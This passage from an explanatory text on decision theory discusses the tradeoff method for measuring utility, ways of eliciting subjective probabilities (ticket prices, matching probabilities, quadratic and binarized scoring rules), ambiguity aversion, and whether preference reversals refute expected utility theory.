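The probability-equivalent method had given the same sum a utility of .53. Vieider attributes the difference to people who switch at arbitrary points. If someone switches at 50% on both lists, the first method gives 150 rupees a utility of 1 and the second gives it 0. Noise can therefore distort a method's results even when the sure sum is removed.

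Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, devised a method that also makes the probabilities cancel. In one experiment, people imagined choosing between two foreign investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. Nobody told them the candidates' chances. These are the average answers of 13 finance researchers, in thousands of German marks:

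1. The old investment pays 80 if candidate 1 wins and 100 if candidate 2 wins. The new one pays only 10 if candidate 1 wins. To find it equally good, the researchers wanted it to pay 215 if candidate 2 won.
2. The old investment now pays 215 instead of 100 if candidate 2 wins, and everything else stays the same. The researchers wanted 345 from the new one.
3. Two more rounds, each starting from the previous answer, gave 503 and 709.

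Let π be the weight a person gives to a victory for candidate 2. The first answer implies

π·u(215) + (1 − π)·u(10) = π·u(100) + (1 − π)·u(80)

and therefore

π·[u(215) − u(100)] = (1 − π)·[u(80) − u(10)]

The right-hand side is the same in every round, so if π is also the same, the steps from 100 to 215, from 215 to 345, from 345 to 503 and from 503 to 709 all add the same utility. The analyst does not need to know π, which can be a distorted probability. The steps grow from 115 to 206, so each additional mark added less utility for these researchers as the sums rose.

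Wakker and Deneffe also compared their method with the two standard ones. In another experiment, people imagined choosing between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. Each person's answers to the tradeoff questions divided the utility scale into four equal steps, so the three numbers of years between the endpoints had utilities of .25, .50 and .75. The probability-equivalent method should have given the same three utilities.

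| Utility by the tradeoff method | Probability equivalent: years of life | Probability equivalent: money |
|---|---|---|
| .25 | .54 | .36 |
| .50 | .70 | .56 |
| .75 | .88 | .79 |

Certainty equivalents came closer to the tradeoff answers, and for money did not differ significantly from them. For years of life, they implied significantly more risk aversion than the tradeoff answers did, though less than the probability equivalents. People seemed more cautious about years of life than about money under the two standard methods, but the tradeoff method gave curves of similar shape for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution came from departures from expected utility, not from the utility of living longer.

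Distorted probabilities cannot explain the whole conflict. If they did, the first row of the table would mean that people give a 54% chance a weight of just .25, and a 50% chance even less. A 50-50 gamble between living 6 and 31.5 years, the average range in this experiment, should then be worth less than 11.3 years, the average point with a utility of .25, but people valued it at 15.2 years. Only 20 of the 41 participants stated probability equivalents, but the discrepancy is large, and it fits Hershey and Schoemaker's finding that distorted probabilities are not the only cause.

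The tradeoff method has weaknesses too. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects every later step. If participants played one of the gambles for real money, someone who saw how the questions were linked could also exaggerate early answers to get better gambles later. But scale compatibility, the tendency to give extra weight to the sum being adjusted, acts like a higher π and cancels if it is equally strong in every round.

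Whether π stays constant is disputed. *Range-Fixed Trade-Off Method* (2026) cites evidence that people give the same probability less weight when the possible payoffs are more spread out. In the election example, the highest payoff rises from 215 to 709. A weight that fell from .38 in the first round to .25 in the last would have produced the same first and last steps even if the researchers' utility had been proportional to money. An analyst who assumed that π was constant would then mistake the change in weight for curvature in the utility function.

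The 2026 method adds a third outcome to each gamble and keeps the highest and lowest payoffs constant. In an experiment, it produced flatter utility curves than the original method, as one would expect if the original's widening range of payoffs had exaggerated the curvature. But the new questions were also more complicated, and the flatter curves are not necessarily more accurate.

In both versions, the analyst needs to know how the person weights probabilities, as well as their utility curve, to price a gamble. The analyst measures this weighting with a probability-equivalent question, asking the person what chance of the largest sum is as good as a smaller sum for certain. A person who treats the sure sum as a reference point will demand better odds here too, and the analyst may record their dislike of losses as a distorted view of probability.

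## Subjective probabilities from prices, choices and stated beliefs

Most of the gambles in the earlier experiments had stated odds. A bet on an election does not, and an analyst who wants to advise someone about such a bet needs their subjective probability as well as their utility curve. In Savage's theory, a person's preferences determine both. In practice, researchers have four main ways to find out how likely a person thinks an event is:

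- They can ask for the price of a ticket that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.
- They can look for the person's matching probability, which is the chance of winning that makes a lottery exactly as good as a bet on the event with the same prize.
- They can ask for a probability and pay the person by a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment according to the report and what actually happens.
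- They can simply ask, without rewarding accuracy.

A person with a single firm belief may still give different probabilities when they are inferred from prices, inferred from choices or stated directly. Some of the differences come from the person's attitude to risk, and an analyst who knows their utility curve can correct for them. Others remain whatever the shape of the curve, as preference reversals do.

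### Ticket prices and matching probabilities

*Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) associates Bruno de Finetti with the idea that subjective probabilities are prices at which a person would trade. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens. Someone who finds the ticket exactly as good as $70 has a probability of .7 for the event. A second ticket, which pays $100 if the event does not happen, should then be worth $30 to them, because holding both tickets guarantees $100.

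This reasoning assumes that utility is proportional to money. Suppose Clara thinks a candidate has a .7 chance of winning an election, and her utility for a gain of x dollars is √x.

| Ticket pays $100 if the candidate | Expected utility | Lowest selling price | Price as a probability | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | .7 × √100 = 7 | 7² = $49 | .49 | .70 |
| Loses | .3 × √100 = 3 | 3² = $9 | .09 | .30 |
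| Sum | | $58 | .58 | 1.00 |

If we read Clara's prices as probabilities, they suggest that she sees a 42% chance of the candidate neither winning nor losing. Her beliefs are consistent, but her prices are low because each ticket on its own is risky and she dislikes risk. The prices also depend on what else she owns. If she already held both tickets, she would want about $74 to sell the first or $37 to sell the second, and these prices sum to more than $100.

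An analyst who knows Clara's utility curve can recover her beliefs by dividing utilities instead of dollars, since √49/√100 = .7 and √9/√100 = .3. But any error in the curve leads to an error in the probabilities. In the earlier example of a person whose utility curve depended on the method of measurement, the two curves had exponents of .76 and .56, so a price of $49 would imply a probability of .58 under the first curve and .67 under the second.

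The correction would hardly matter if Clara's square-root curve applied to her total wealth instead of her gains. With $10,000 in the bank, she would price the tickets at $69.95 and $29.95. But people in experiments are often clearly averse to risk even with small sums.

Using matching probabilities avoids this problem. The analyst looks for the chance q at which Clara finds a lottery for $100 as good as the first ticket. Then q·u(100) = .7·u(100), and because the prize is the same on both sides, q is .7 whatever the shape of her utility curve. Probability weighting also cancels if she weights the candidate's chances and the lottery's chances the same way.

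Andersen and colleagues describe a version of the BDM procedure in which Clara states a probability instead of a price, and the random offer is a lottery for the same prize. She gets the lottery if its chance of winning is higher than her answer, and otherwise keeps the ticket. Answering honestly is her best strategy for the same reason as when she states a price.

### Scoring rules and aversion to risk

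The most popular scoring rule is the quadratic one. In the version that Andersen and colleagues used, a person who reports probability r receives, in dollars,

100 − 100(1 − r)² if the event happens, and 100 − 100r² if it does not

If the person's true probability is π, their average payment is

100·[1 − π(1 − π) − (r − π)²]

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = π. Someone who cares only about the average payment should therefore report their true belief. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

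Clara also cares about the spread between the two payments. The last column of the table shows the guaranteed amount she would value as much as each report.

| Report | Payment if the candidate wins | Payment if the candidate loses | Average payment | Worth to Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| .65 | $87.75 | $57.75 | $78.75 | **$78.09** |
| .70 | $91.00 | $51.00 | **$79.00** | $77.79 |
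| .80 | $96.00 | $36.00 | $78.00 | $74.97 |

Clara's best report is about .65. By moving her report towards one half, she gives up 25 cents on average but gets $6.75 more if the candidate loses. A report of one half removes all the risk, so a sufficiently risk-averse person will report close to one half. Clara's best report for the candidate's defeat is .35, so her two reports sum to 1 and, unlike with the ticket prices, nobody could tell from them that anything is wrong.

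Some experimenters prefer a linear rule, which is easier to explain. It pays 100r dollars if the event happens and 100(1 − r) if it does not. This rule is not proper, because a person who cares only about the average payment should report 1 whenever they think the event is more likely than not. Clara's best report is about .84, because a report of 1 would leave her with nothing if the candidate lost. An analyst who knows her utility curve can recover .7 from either .65 or .84.

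Andersen and colleagues made this correction with real data. Their 140 participants chose among lotteries with known odds and prizes of up to $100, which revealed their attitudes to risk, and reported their beliefs under one of the two rules. The corrected probabilities were very different from those implied by assuming that participants were indifferent to risk. They also differed significantly depending on whether the analysis assumed expected utility or rank-dependent utility. An analyst correcting a report therefore has to choose a theory of risk as well as measure a utility curve.

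### Paying in chances instead of money

It would be simpler to remove the effect of risk aversion before people answer. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a rule that fixes the prize, so a more accurate report raises only the chance of winning it. In the quadratic version, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. These are the payments from the previous table with dollars changed into percentage points.

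With only one prize at stake, Clara's expected utility is her overall chance of winning multiplied by the utility of the prize, so she does best by making that chance as high as possible. An honest report of .7 gives her a 79% chance of winning, while .65 gives her 78.75%, so her utility curve no longer gives her a reason to move her report towards one half. However, she has to combine two stages of uncertainty, first the election and then the draw for the prize. This reduction of compound lotteries also caused problems for the BDM procedure.

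Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, report evidence that payment in chances works as intended. In an earlier experiment with events that either happen or do not, it changed people's reports in a way consistent with removing risk aversion. In their new experiment, it should make almost no difference, because in theory ordinary risk aversion barely affects reports of a whole distribution. Students saw a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the percentage of red ones. Estimates from students paid in chances were 2 percentage points higher than those from students paid in money, a difference that was not statistically significant.

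### When people see how they will be paid

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule in a setting where they knew what people should report. They chose one of two urns at random and told participants the chance that it was the red one, for example 8 in 10. Participants then reported how likely they thought the red urn was, for a chance to win $8. The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 people differed in how much else they knew about the payment.

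| What participants knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the odds were not even |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description in words of how the draw worked | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy paid best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Full information about the incentives roughly doubled the number of false reports. When the odds were not even, more than half of the false reports in the fully informed group lay between the true odds and one half. The group that knew only that accuracy paid best showed no comparable pattern. Another group started with the same limited information but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

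People may have been tempted to misreport because a false report seemed to gain more than it lost. When the red urn has an 8 in 10 chance, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of .7 changes these to 91% and 51%. Losing 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks attractive to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely, and the mistake lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. With the calculator, reports were no longer pulled towards one half, but many were still false, so trouble combining the two stages was probably only part of the cause.

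Risk aversion does not seem to explain the false reports. The binarized rule is supposed to make it irrelevant, and participants' attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their false reports. An analyst therefore could not correct these reports by measuring each person's utility curve.

The distortion can change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women, in which participants also reported how likely they thought they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants were not given details of the incentives, women reported probabilities 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well did, and this difference in confidence explained part of the gap in entry. When participants were given the details, the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points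 and explained none of the gap.

Danz and colleagues got the most accurate reports by withholding the details of the incentives, but they were uneasy about recommending this, since people who do not know the incentives have to take the experimenter's word that honesty pays. They also tested the ordinary quadratic rule and again found more false reports among people who saw the incentives. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon found that methods with complex incentives did not always produce better data online than simply asking people what they believe.

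### Bets with unknown odds

The clearest conflict between choices and prices comes from bets with the same prize that differ only in what people know about the odds. In *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion*, Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2011) showed 59 econometrics students two urns of 40 balls. The known urn held 20 red and 20 black balls, while the unknown urn held red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Each student picked a color and then an urn to draw from, and would win €50 if the ball matched. On the same sheet, they stated the most they would pay for a bet on each urn.

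Buying bids can legitimately disagree with choices when the prizes differ, but here both urns offer the same €50. A person should therefore bid more for the urn they think gives the better chance of winning, whatever the shape of their utility curve. If someone bids more for the known urn but chooses the unknown one, their bid implies that they think the unknown urn gives them less than an even chance, while their choice implies that they think it gives them at least an even chance.

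Of the 59 students, 22 chose the unknown urn. Half of these 22 bid more for the known urn, nine bid the same for both, and only two bid more for the urn they had chosen. None of the 37 who chose the known urn bid more for the unknown one. Trautmann and colleagues then varied the way participants valued the bets:

| How participants valued the bets | Chose the unknown urn but valued the known one more | Chose the known urn but valued the unknown one more |
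|---|---|---|
| Imaginary buying bids | 11 of 22 | 0 of 37 |
| Buying bids under the BDM procedure | 6 of 15 | 1 of 59 |
| Buying bids in a laboratory, with every choice played for money | 9 of 17 | 0 of 46 |
| Selling bids | 5 of 27 | 1 of 62 |
| Choices between each bet and sure sums | 2 of 26 | 4 of 53 |

Trautmann and colleagues think that buyers judge the unknown urn against the known one because the known odds make that urn easier to price. A bet on the unknown urn can pay €50 more than a bet on the known urn, €50 less, or the same. If losses count for more than gains, the unknown urn looks worse even to someone who thinks a €50 gain and a €50 loss are equally likely. A person choosing between the urns doesn't have to work out a price and may compare each bet with winning nothing.

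The interviews in the laboratory version fit this account. The nine people with conflicting answers said they started from the known urn's price and reduced it because the other urn was more uncertain. None of them wanted to change a choice when the experimenters pointed out the conflict. The last row of the table also fits, because the reversals almost disappeared when people only chose between a bet and a sure sum and so never had to derive one urn's value from the other's. Each list had only nine sure sums, so many people gave both urns the same value and small differences may have gone unnoticed. But among those who had chosen the unknown urn and valued the two differently, eight of ten now gave the unknown urn the higher value.

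The buying bids are also hard to reconcile with any subjective probability. The probabilities of red and black in the unknown urn sum to 1, so at least one of them must be .5 or more. Since the students could pick their color, the unknown urn was never the worse bet for someone who picked the likelier one. Yet 42 of the 59 students bid more for the known urn. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg made it famous with urns like these in 1961.

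Ambiguity aversion also affects matching probabilities. A person who prefers to bet on the known urn whichever color wins might have matching probabilities of .45 for red and .45 for black in the unknown urn. These sum to .90, less than 1, as Clara's ticket prices did, but correcting for the utility curve won't help here because the curve has already canceled out.

Unknown odds also make the classic reversals between P bets and $ bets more common. In *Preference reversals under ambiguity* (2011), participants priced and chose between bets knowing only a range for the chance of winning. They asked more for the $ bets and less for the P bets than when the chance was fixed at the middle of the range.

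### Stated beliefs and moves in games

A researcher who cannot tell whether a stated belief is true can still check whether the person acts on it. VoxEU's *‘Truth serums’* describes a laboratory experiment with 206 students that used this test to compare several methods. The experiment also tested whether people's probabilities matched the true ones and whether they summed to 100%. Clara's ticket prices would fail this last test, but her shaded report under the quadratic rule would pass it.

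Games are a demanding test of whether people act on their beliefs, because a player's best move usually depends on what the other player will do. In the made-up game below, the opponent moves left, center or right, and the table shows how many points the player earns.

| Player's move | Opponent left | Opponent center | Opponent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Middle | 40 | 60 | 50 |
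| Bottom | 30 | 40 | 80 |

Suppose a player says that the opponent will go left with probability .6, center with .3 and right with .1. Playing top then earns 59 points on average, middle 47 and bottom 38, so top is the best response. If the player chooses middle instead, an observer who sees only that choice and assumes that the player wants as many points as possible will infer a subjective probability of at most .5 for left, although the player stated .6.

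In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had participants play 14 different two-player games with three possible moves per player, and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's moves was. On average, participants failed to make the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) includes a table of earlier results, which lists the share of best responses in these games as 52%, or 59% when participants stated their beliefs before moving. Random moves would be best responses 33% of the time.

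Other experiments have found rates from 56% to 89%. The 89% rate comes from games with only two moves per player, where random play would score 50%.

However, a player who cares about the opponent's payoff, or who dislikes risk, could hold the stated belief and still have a good reason to move middle. To address part of this objection, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, had people first rate how much they valued each pair of payoffs, then state their beliefs, and only then move. Even then, just over half of the moves were best responses.

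Asking for beliefs may also change how people play. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found such an effect in a repeated game, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were very unequal. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's working paper, also titled *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, reports mostly insignificant effects, so this probably does not explain the mismatch in their study.

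Wolff and Folli suggest that people are often unsure of their own beliefs. In their model, a person has a range of probabilities in mind and draws a new one each time they need it. For example, someone betting on a football match in which the favorite's best striker is injured might put the team's chances at 60% in one conversation and 33% on the way home, although nothing has happened in between. Suppose there are two possible moves and 30% of a person's draws favor the less promising one. If the draws are independent, the person's stated belief and move will conflict 42% of the time (2 × .3 × .7), even though both come from the same range of beliefs.

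In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people each chose one of four boxes. They won €7 if their choice differed from that of a randomly selected participant in an earlier study, so they should have picked the box they thought that person was least likely to have chosen. They did so about 68% of the time. Seeing more of the earlier choices did not improve the average, apparently because evidence that contradicts a person's first guess makes them less certain. In a follow-up, Wolff and Folli asked for the same beliefs again after a seven-second pause. People often gave different answers, although they had learned nothing new and the binarized rule gave them no reason to change a settled belief.

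Some of the mismatch in other games is therefore probably noise of this kind. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found a systematic difference between stated beliefs and moves, which fresh draws from one range of beliefs would not produce. Their participants' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's payoffs when predicting the opponent's move than when choosing their own. A statistical test that allowed for noise in both tasks still rejected the hypothesis that the moves were responses to the stated beliefs.

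## What the experiments mean for expected utility theory

Savage's theorem derives a utility function and a probability function from any preference order that satisfies his axioms. Choices and prices often rank the same bets differently, so a theorist has to decide which ranking to use as the preference order.

If a theorist pools all the answers, and someone chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher, the pooled relation ranks each bet above the other and no utility function can represent it. The theorist can instead apply the theorem to choices and prices separately. Prices are numbers, so they always give a complete and transitive order, however haphazardly the person arrived at them. That order may still violate independence, and the choices may violate transitivity as well, so the theorist can end up with two pairs of functions, one pair or none.

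Even if a person's choices and bids yielded different utility and subjective probability functions, that would not prove that the person's values or beliefs had changed, because the theorem identifies these functions only if the person combines them by the expected-utility rule. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) studied ratings of how attractive gambles are, and concluded that people may change the combination rule while their utilities and subjective probabilities stay the same.

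A P bet offers a 90% chance of $5, and a $ bet offers a 30% chance of $16. Both otherwise pay nothing. If a person gives each dollar a utility of 0.05 and adds utility to probability, the P bet scores 1.15 and the $ bet 1.10. If the same person multiplies them instead, the P bet scores 0.225 and the $ bet 0.240, so the $ bet now ranks higher. An analyst who assumed expected utility in both cases would wrongly conclude that the person's values or beliefs had changed.

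### Why weaker axioms do not repair the theory

Economists first tried to explain preference reversals by dropping the independence or transitivity axiom. Without independence, each gamble still has a single value, so people who price gambles honestly must still put the higher price on the one they choose. Dropping independence can therefore explain reversals only if the payment rule gives people a reason to misstate their prices, and reversals also occur without such a rule. Without transitivity, someone can choose the P bet and still honestly price the $ bet higher.

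Relaxing transitivity or independence does not explain why a person would state a value of £18 for a bet but give the bet up for a sure £8. This conflict involves one bet and one sum of money, whereas transitivity concerns at least three options and independence concerns mixtures of gambles. Such conflicts were common in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment at Warwick.

The experiments violate procedure invariance. Braga defines theories of rational choice by this assumption, so the violation counts against all of them, not just expected utility. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* adds that experiments eventually contradicted the explanations that Loomes and Sugden, Holt, and Karni and Safra had based on weaker axioms.

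Braga allows that people may care how they reach an outcome, in which case the description of the outcome should include the process. For example, a seller might dread watching a ticket they sold for $4 win $16. Redescribing outcomes this way can reconcile almost any answers with expected utility theory. But then the two tasks have different outcomes, so utilities measured in one need not predict answers in the other, which was Lichtenstein and Slovic's original complaint.

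### Preferences constructed during the task

Slovic concludes that people often have no existing preferences among complex or unfamiliar options and construct them while answering. The methods they use depend on the question. For example, they use anchoring to set prices and rely on the most important attribute to make choices.

Some of Slovic's evidence comes from problems without gambles. In one, respondents chose between two highway safety programs, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. In another study, Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

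The idea that people construct their preferences explains little unless it predicts which method they will use. Scale compatibility predicts that if people overprice $ bets because prizes and prices are both in dollars, reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky used prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as predicted. The remaining reversals suggest that matching units are only part of the cause.

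Constructed preferences can still be orderly. People at Warwick seem to have used a consistent method for each task, without the same ranking guiding both. Expected utility, or some other formula, might then describe behavior in one task well but fail to predict behavior in the other.

### Preferences discovered through practice

Plott reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but need incentives, practice and feedback to discover them. People make mistakes when they answer unfamiliar questions, but with enough experience their considered choices reveal their preferences. On this view, psychology is needed only to explain the mistakes.

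Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts that Kahneman objected to this division of labor because he thought rational choices needed a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones. Vision is a similar case. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance. A psychologist who took accurate vision for granted and explained only the illusions would miss how vision works.

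In a 2005 review of the evidence, Braga and Starmer distinguished institutional learning, in which people find out how their circumstances work, from value learning, in which they find out what they like. According to Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Braga and Starmer speculated that both kinds of learning could remove reversals. The distinction makes the evidence from markets harder to interpret, because a participant who becomes more consistent may have learned only how the auction works.

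Simple repetition has had mixed effects. Braga reports that in a 1971 experiment by Harold Lindman, prices had moved closer to choices by the sixth round. When Pommerehne and colleagues let people play one of their decisions for real and then repeat the whole task, the number of reversals did not fall significantly.

Kim and Hoffman had 42 of their 77 participants watch the experimenters play each bet ten times before answering. Leaving out ties, 7 of the 26 people in this group who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher, compared with 9 of 16 in the control group. But people who chose the P bet after watching asked an average of $5.16 for it, compared with $3.94 in the control group, even though it could never pay more than $4. A few confused answers, some of which Kim and Hoffman recorded as $9.99, may have inflated the average. Still, greater consistency did not mean that people had learned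 what the bet was worth.

Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested discovery against the shaping hypothesis that people with vague preferences adjust their valuations towards the prices they see. Two hundred students tasted a mixture of vinegar and a soft drink, then stated in six rounds of an auction how much money they would want for drinking more of it. Tufano randomly assigned them to 32 small markets, so if practice revealed each person's fixed distaste for the drink, average bids should have stayed similar across markets.

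In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce with so many small groups. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%. People had converged on different valuations in different markets, as the shaping hypothesis predicts. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues also found that uninformative prices affected valuations, and that market experience sometimes strengthened the effect.

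A defender of discovery can reply that six rounds were too few. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, worried about this kind of reply because it seems to protect expected utility theory from contrary evidence. Stable answers also wouldn't prove that discovery was complete. According to *Preference Discovery*, people's choices can settle into a consistent ranking that does not match their underlying tastes, and the error can last a lifetime. This is most likely with things they rarely encounter or expect to dislike. Surgery is both rare and unpleasant to expect, so decision analysts can't rely on practice to correct their clients' choices in the cases where clients most need advice.

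### A separate theory for prices

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce limited the theory to choices. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) note in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that his 2000 work studies preferences in terms of choice, not judgment. If a price is a judgment, prices need a separate theory, and a conflict between prices and choices no longer refutes the theory of choice.

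Luce had earlier tried to connect the two tasks. Luce, Mellers and Chang (1993), in *Is Choice the Correct Primitive?*, start from certainty equivalents and derive choices from them:

1. The person gives each gamble a certainty equivalent.
2. These values determine a reference level for the set of options.
3. The person recodes every outcome as a gain or loss from that level and values each gamble again.
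4. They choose the gamble with the highest new value.

Suppose someone values the two bets at their averages, $4.50 for the P bet and $4.80 for the $ bet, and takes the midpoint of $4.65 as the reference level. Relative to that level, the P bet offers a 90% chance of gaining 35 cents and a 10% chance of losing $4.65. The $ bet offers a 30% chance of gaining $11.35 and a 70% chance of losing $4.65. If losses count twice as much as gains, the P bet scores about −0.6 and the $ bet about −3.1. The person therefore prices the $ bet higher but chooses the P bet, and a researcher who knew the reference level could predict both answers from one set of values.

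It is hard to separate choice from judgment, because choosing between a gamble and a sure sum can evidently resemble either judging a gamble's value or choosing between two gambles. When people judge the values of gambles, they sometimes violate monotonicity by giving a lower value to a gamble with better outcomes, but they avoid this when choosing between the same gambles. *Violations of Monotonicity and Contextual Effects in Choice-Based Certainty Equivalents* reports that the violations returned when researchers inferred the values from choices between gambles and sure sums. At Warwick, however, inferring values from such choices eliminated most preference reversals.

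Luce also doubted one of the principles behind the theory of choice itself. Luce's *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments* lists four principles of rationality behind subjective expected utility and describes one of them, that people are indifferent between formally equivalent gambles, as the least plausible. Restricting the theory to choices would therefore not save it in its usual form, and would make it less useful to economists, who often want to predict what people will pay.

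### Incomplete preferences

Expected utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Cailloux and Destercke define preference as an attraction that persists for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes of context. By this standard, someone who reverses has no settled preference between the two bets, which is different from being indifferent. Adding ten cents to either bet would make an indifferent person prefer it, but may not be enough for someone who has no preference.

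The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of how a person should decide when they have several utility and probability functions and no reason to settle on one. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permitted combination of these functions. When several options are admissible, the person may choose among them by some other standard, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

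Suppose Dora is unsure how much large winnings matter to her. Her utility for x dollars might be x, √x or something in between.

| Utility of x dollars | Value of the P bet | Value of the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| x | $4.50 | $4.80 |
| √x | $4.05 | $1.44 |

Both bets are admissible, and Dora picks the P bet because it is less likely to leave her with nothing. When she sells, she names the top of each range to be sure she doesn't ask too little, so she prices the $ bet higher. When she buys, she names the bottom of each range to be sure she doesn't pay too much, so she bids more for the P bet. Levi's theory permits but doesn't require these cautious prices, which would help explain why Lichtenstein and Slovic found fewer predicted reversals with buying bids than with selling bids.

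Published discussion of Levi's theory has mostly concerned puzzles other than preference reversals. Patrick Maher, later with Yoshihisa Kashima, disputed whether it describes how people respond to the Allais and Ellsberg problems. Reversals raise separate difficulties for the theory. Participants in 1971 reported moderate to strong preferences when choosing, which would be odd if they had no preference. At Warwick, the average stated value of the $ bet was far above its expected value of £12.50. For the theory to explain this, many people's ranges would have to include a strong taste for risk.

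If a researcher widens the range whenever two answers disagree, the theory can fit almost any answers. An independent sign that preferences are incomplete would help. Cailloux and Destercke mention Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to look for people who will pay a small sum to postpone a decision. If incomplete preferences cause reversals, these people should reverse more often than others.

### Stable preferences measured with error

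Braga accepts that rational people may answer with some randomness, so only the extent to which predicted reversals outnumber unpredicted ones counts, for Braga, as a challenge to the theory. The 2026 reanalysis by O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues weakens that criterion, because predicted reversals can also outnumber unpredicted ones when choices and bids are unequally noisy. But symmetric noise could not explain the reversals at Warwick.

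An older experiment by Slovic supports the same conclusion. People first adjusted pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until they found them equally good. They later had to choose one option from each pair. If symmetric noise were the only influence, the choices should have split about evenly, but people tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute.

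Where noise does explain reversals, the evidence that preferences are stable is not evidence that people weight utilities by probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. The noise model requires each gamble to have a fixed value for each person, but that value could come from rank-dependent utility or some other formula.

### What a money pump proves

People may have good reason to follow expected utility theory even if it describes their actual choices badly. Slovic cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argued that economists resisted preference reversals because they were reluctant to give up a single theory of both actual and rational choice. If the two kinds of choice are treated separately, evidence that people violate the theory does not show whether they should follow it.

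The money pump is the best-known argument that a person's choices and bids should not conflict. It shows that someone whose answers conflict, and who makes every trade those answers seem to allow, will end up with the same bets and less money. Nobody has a reason to want that, so it would be foolish to treat conflicting answers as standing offers to trade.

The money-pump argument assumes that the person will buy a bet at their own selling price, keep the same preferences while losing money, and consider each trade without thinking about the next. Someone who foresees the sequence of trades can avoid the loss by refusing to trade, but they then decline to act on at least one of their answers. The trader also has to alternate between prices and choices, because a person whose choices form one consistent order and whose prices form another would be safe from a trader who used only one kind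 of question.

Someone with incomplete preferences can also lose money through a series of trades, though the problem is milder. Dora might swap the P bet for the $ bet, having no preference between them, and later swap back for a P bet that pays ten cents less. Each trade is permissible on its own, but together they leave her worse off. Unlike someone whose strict preferences run in a circle, Dora can avoid the loss without acting against any preference, by remembering what she gave up.

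Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call preference reversals irrational, arguing that rough methods save effort and that the errors seldom matter in ordinary life. This defends the use of the methods but not the conflicting answers, and it depends on how much harm the mistakes do. It is persuasive for bets where Harrison estimated the average loss at less than a cent, but less so for decisions about a pension or an operation. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, went further and suggested that there may be no single quantity to maximize. If people have many goals with no common measure, they should act as problem solvers, and failing to maximize would not in itself be a fault.

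### Whether an analyst may correct an answer

Some answers are mistakes on their own, such as asking $5 for a bet that cannot pay more than $4. But a $5 price for a bet that might pay $16 conflicts only with the person's other answers, so an analyst needs a reason to revise one answer rather than another.

The client might decide between the conflicting answers. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them, but Sugden points out that they offered no evidence. In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman defended a weaker view, that people sometimes recognize one of their conflicting answers as closer to their "true self". His example was an informal study of whether people would buy theater tickets after losing either their original tickets or the same amount of money. People who first considered the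 lost tickets often said no, then changed to yes when they considered the lost money. Those who began with the lost money said yes and did not change their answer.

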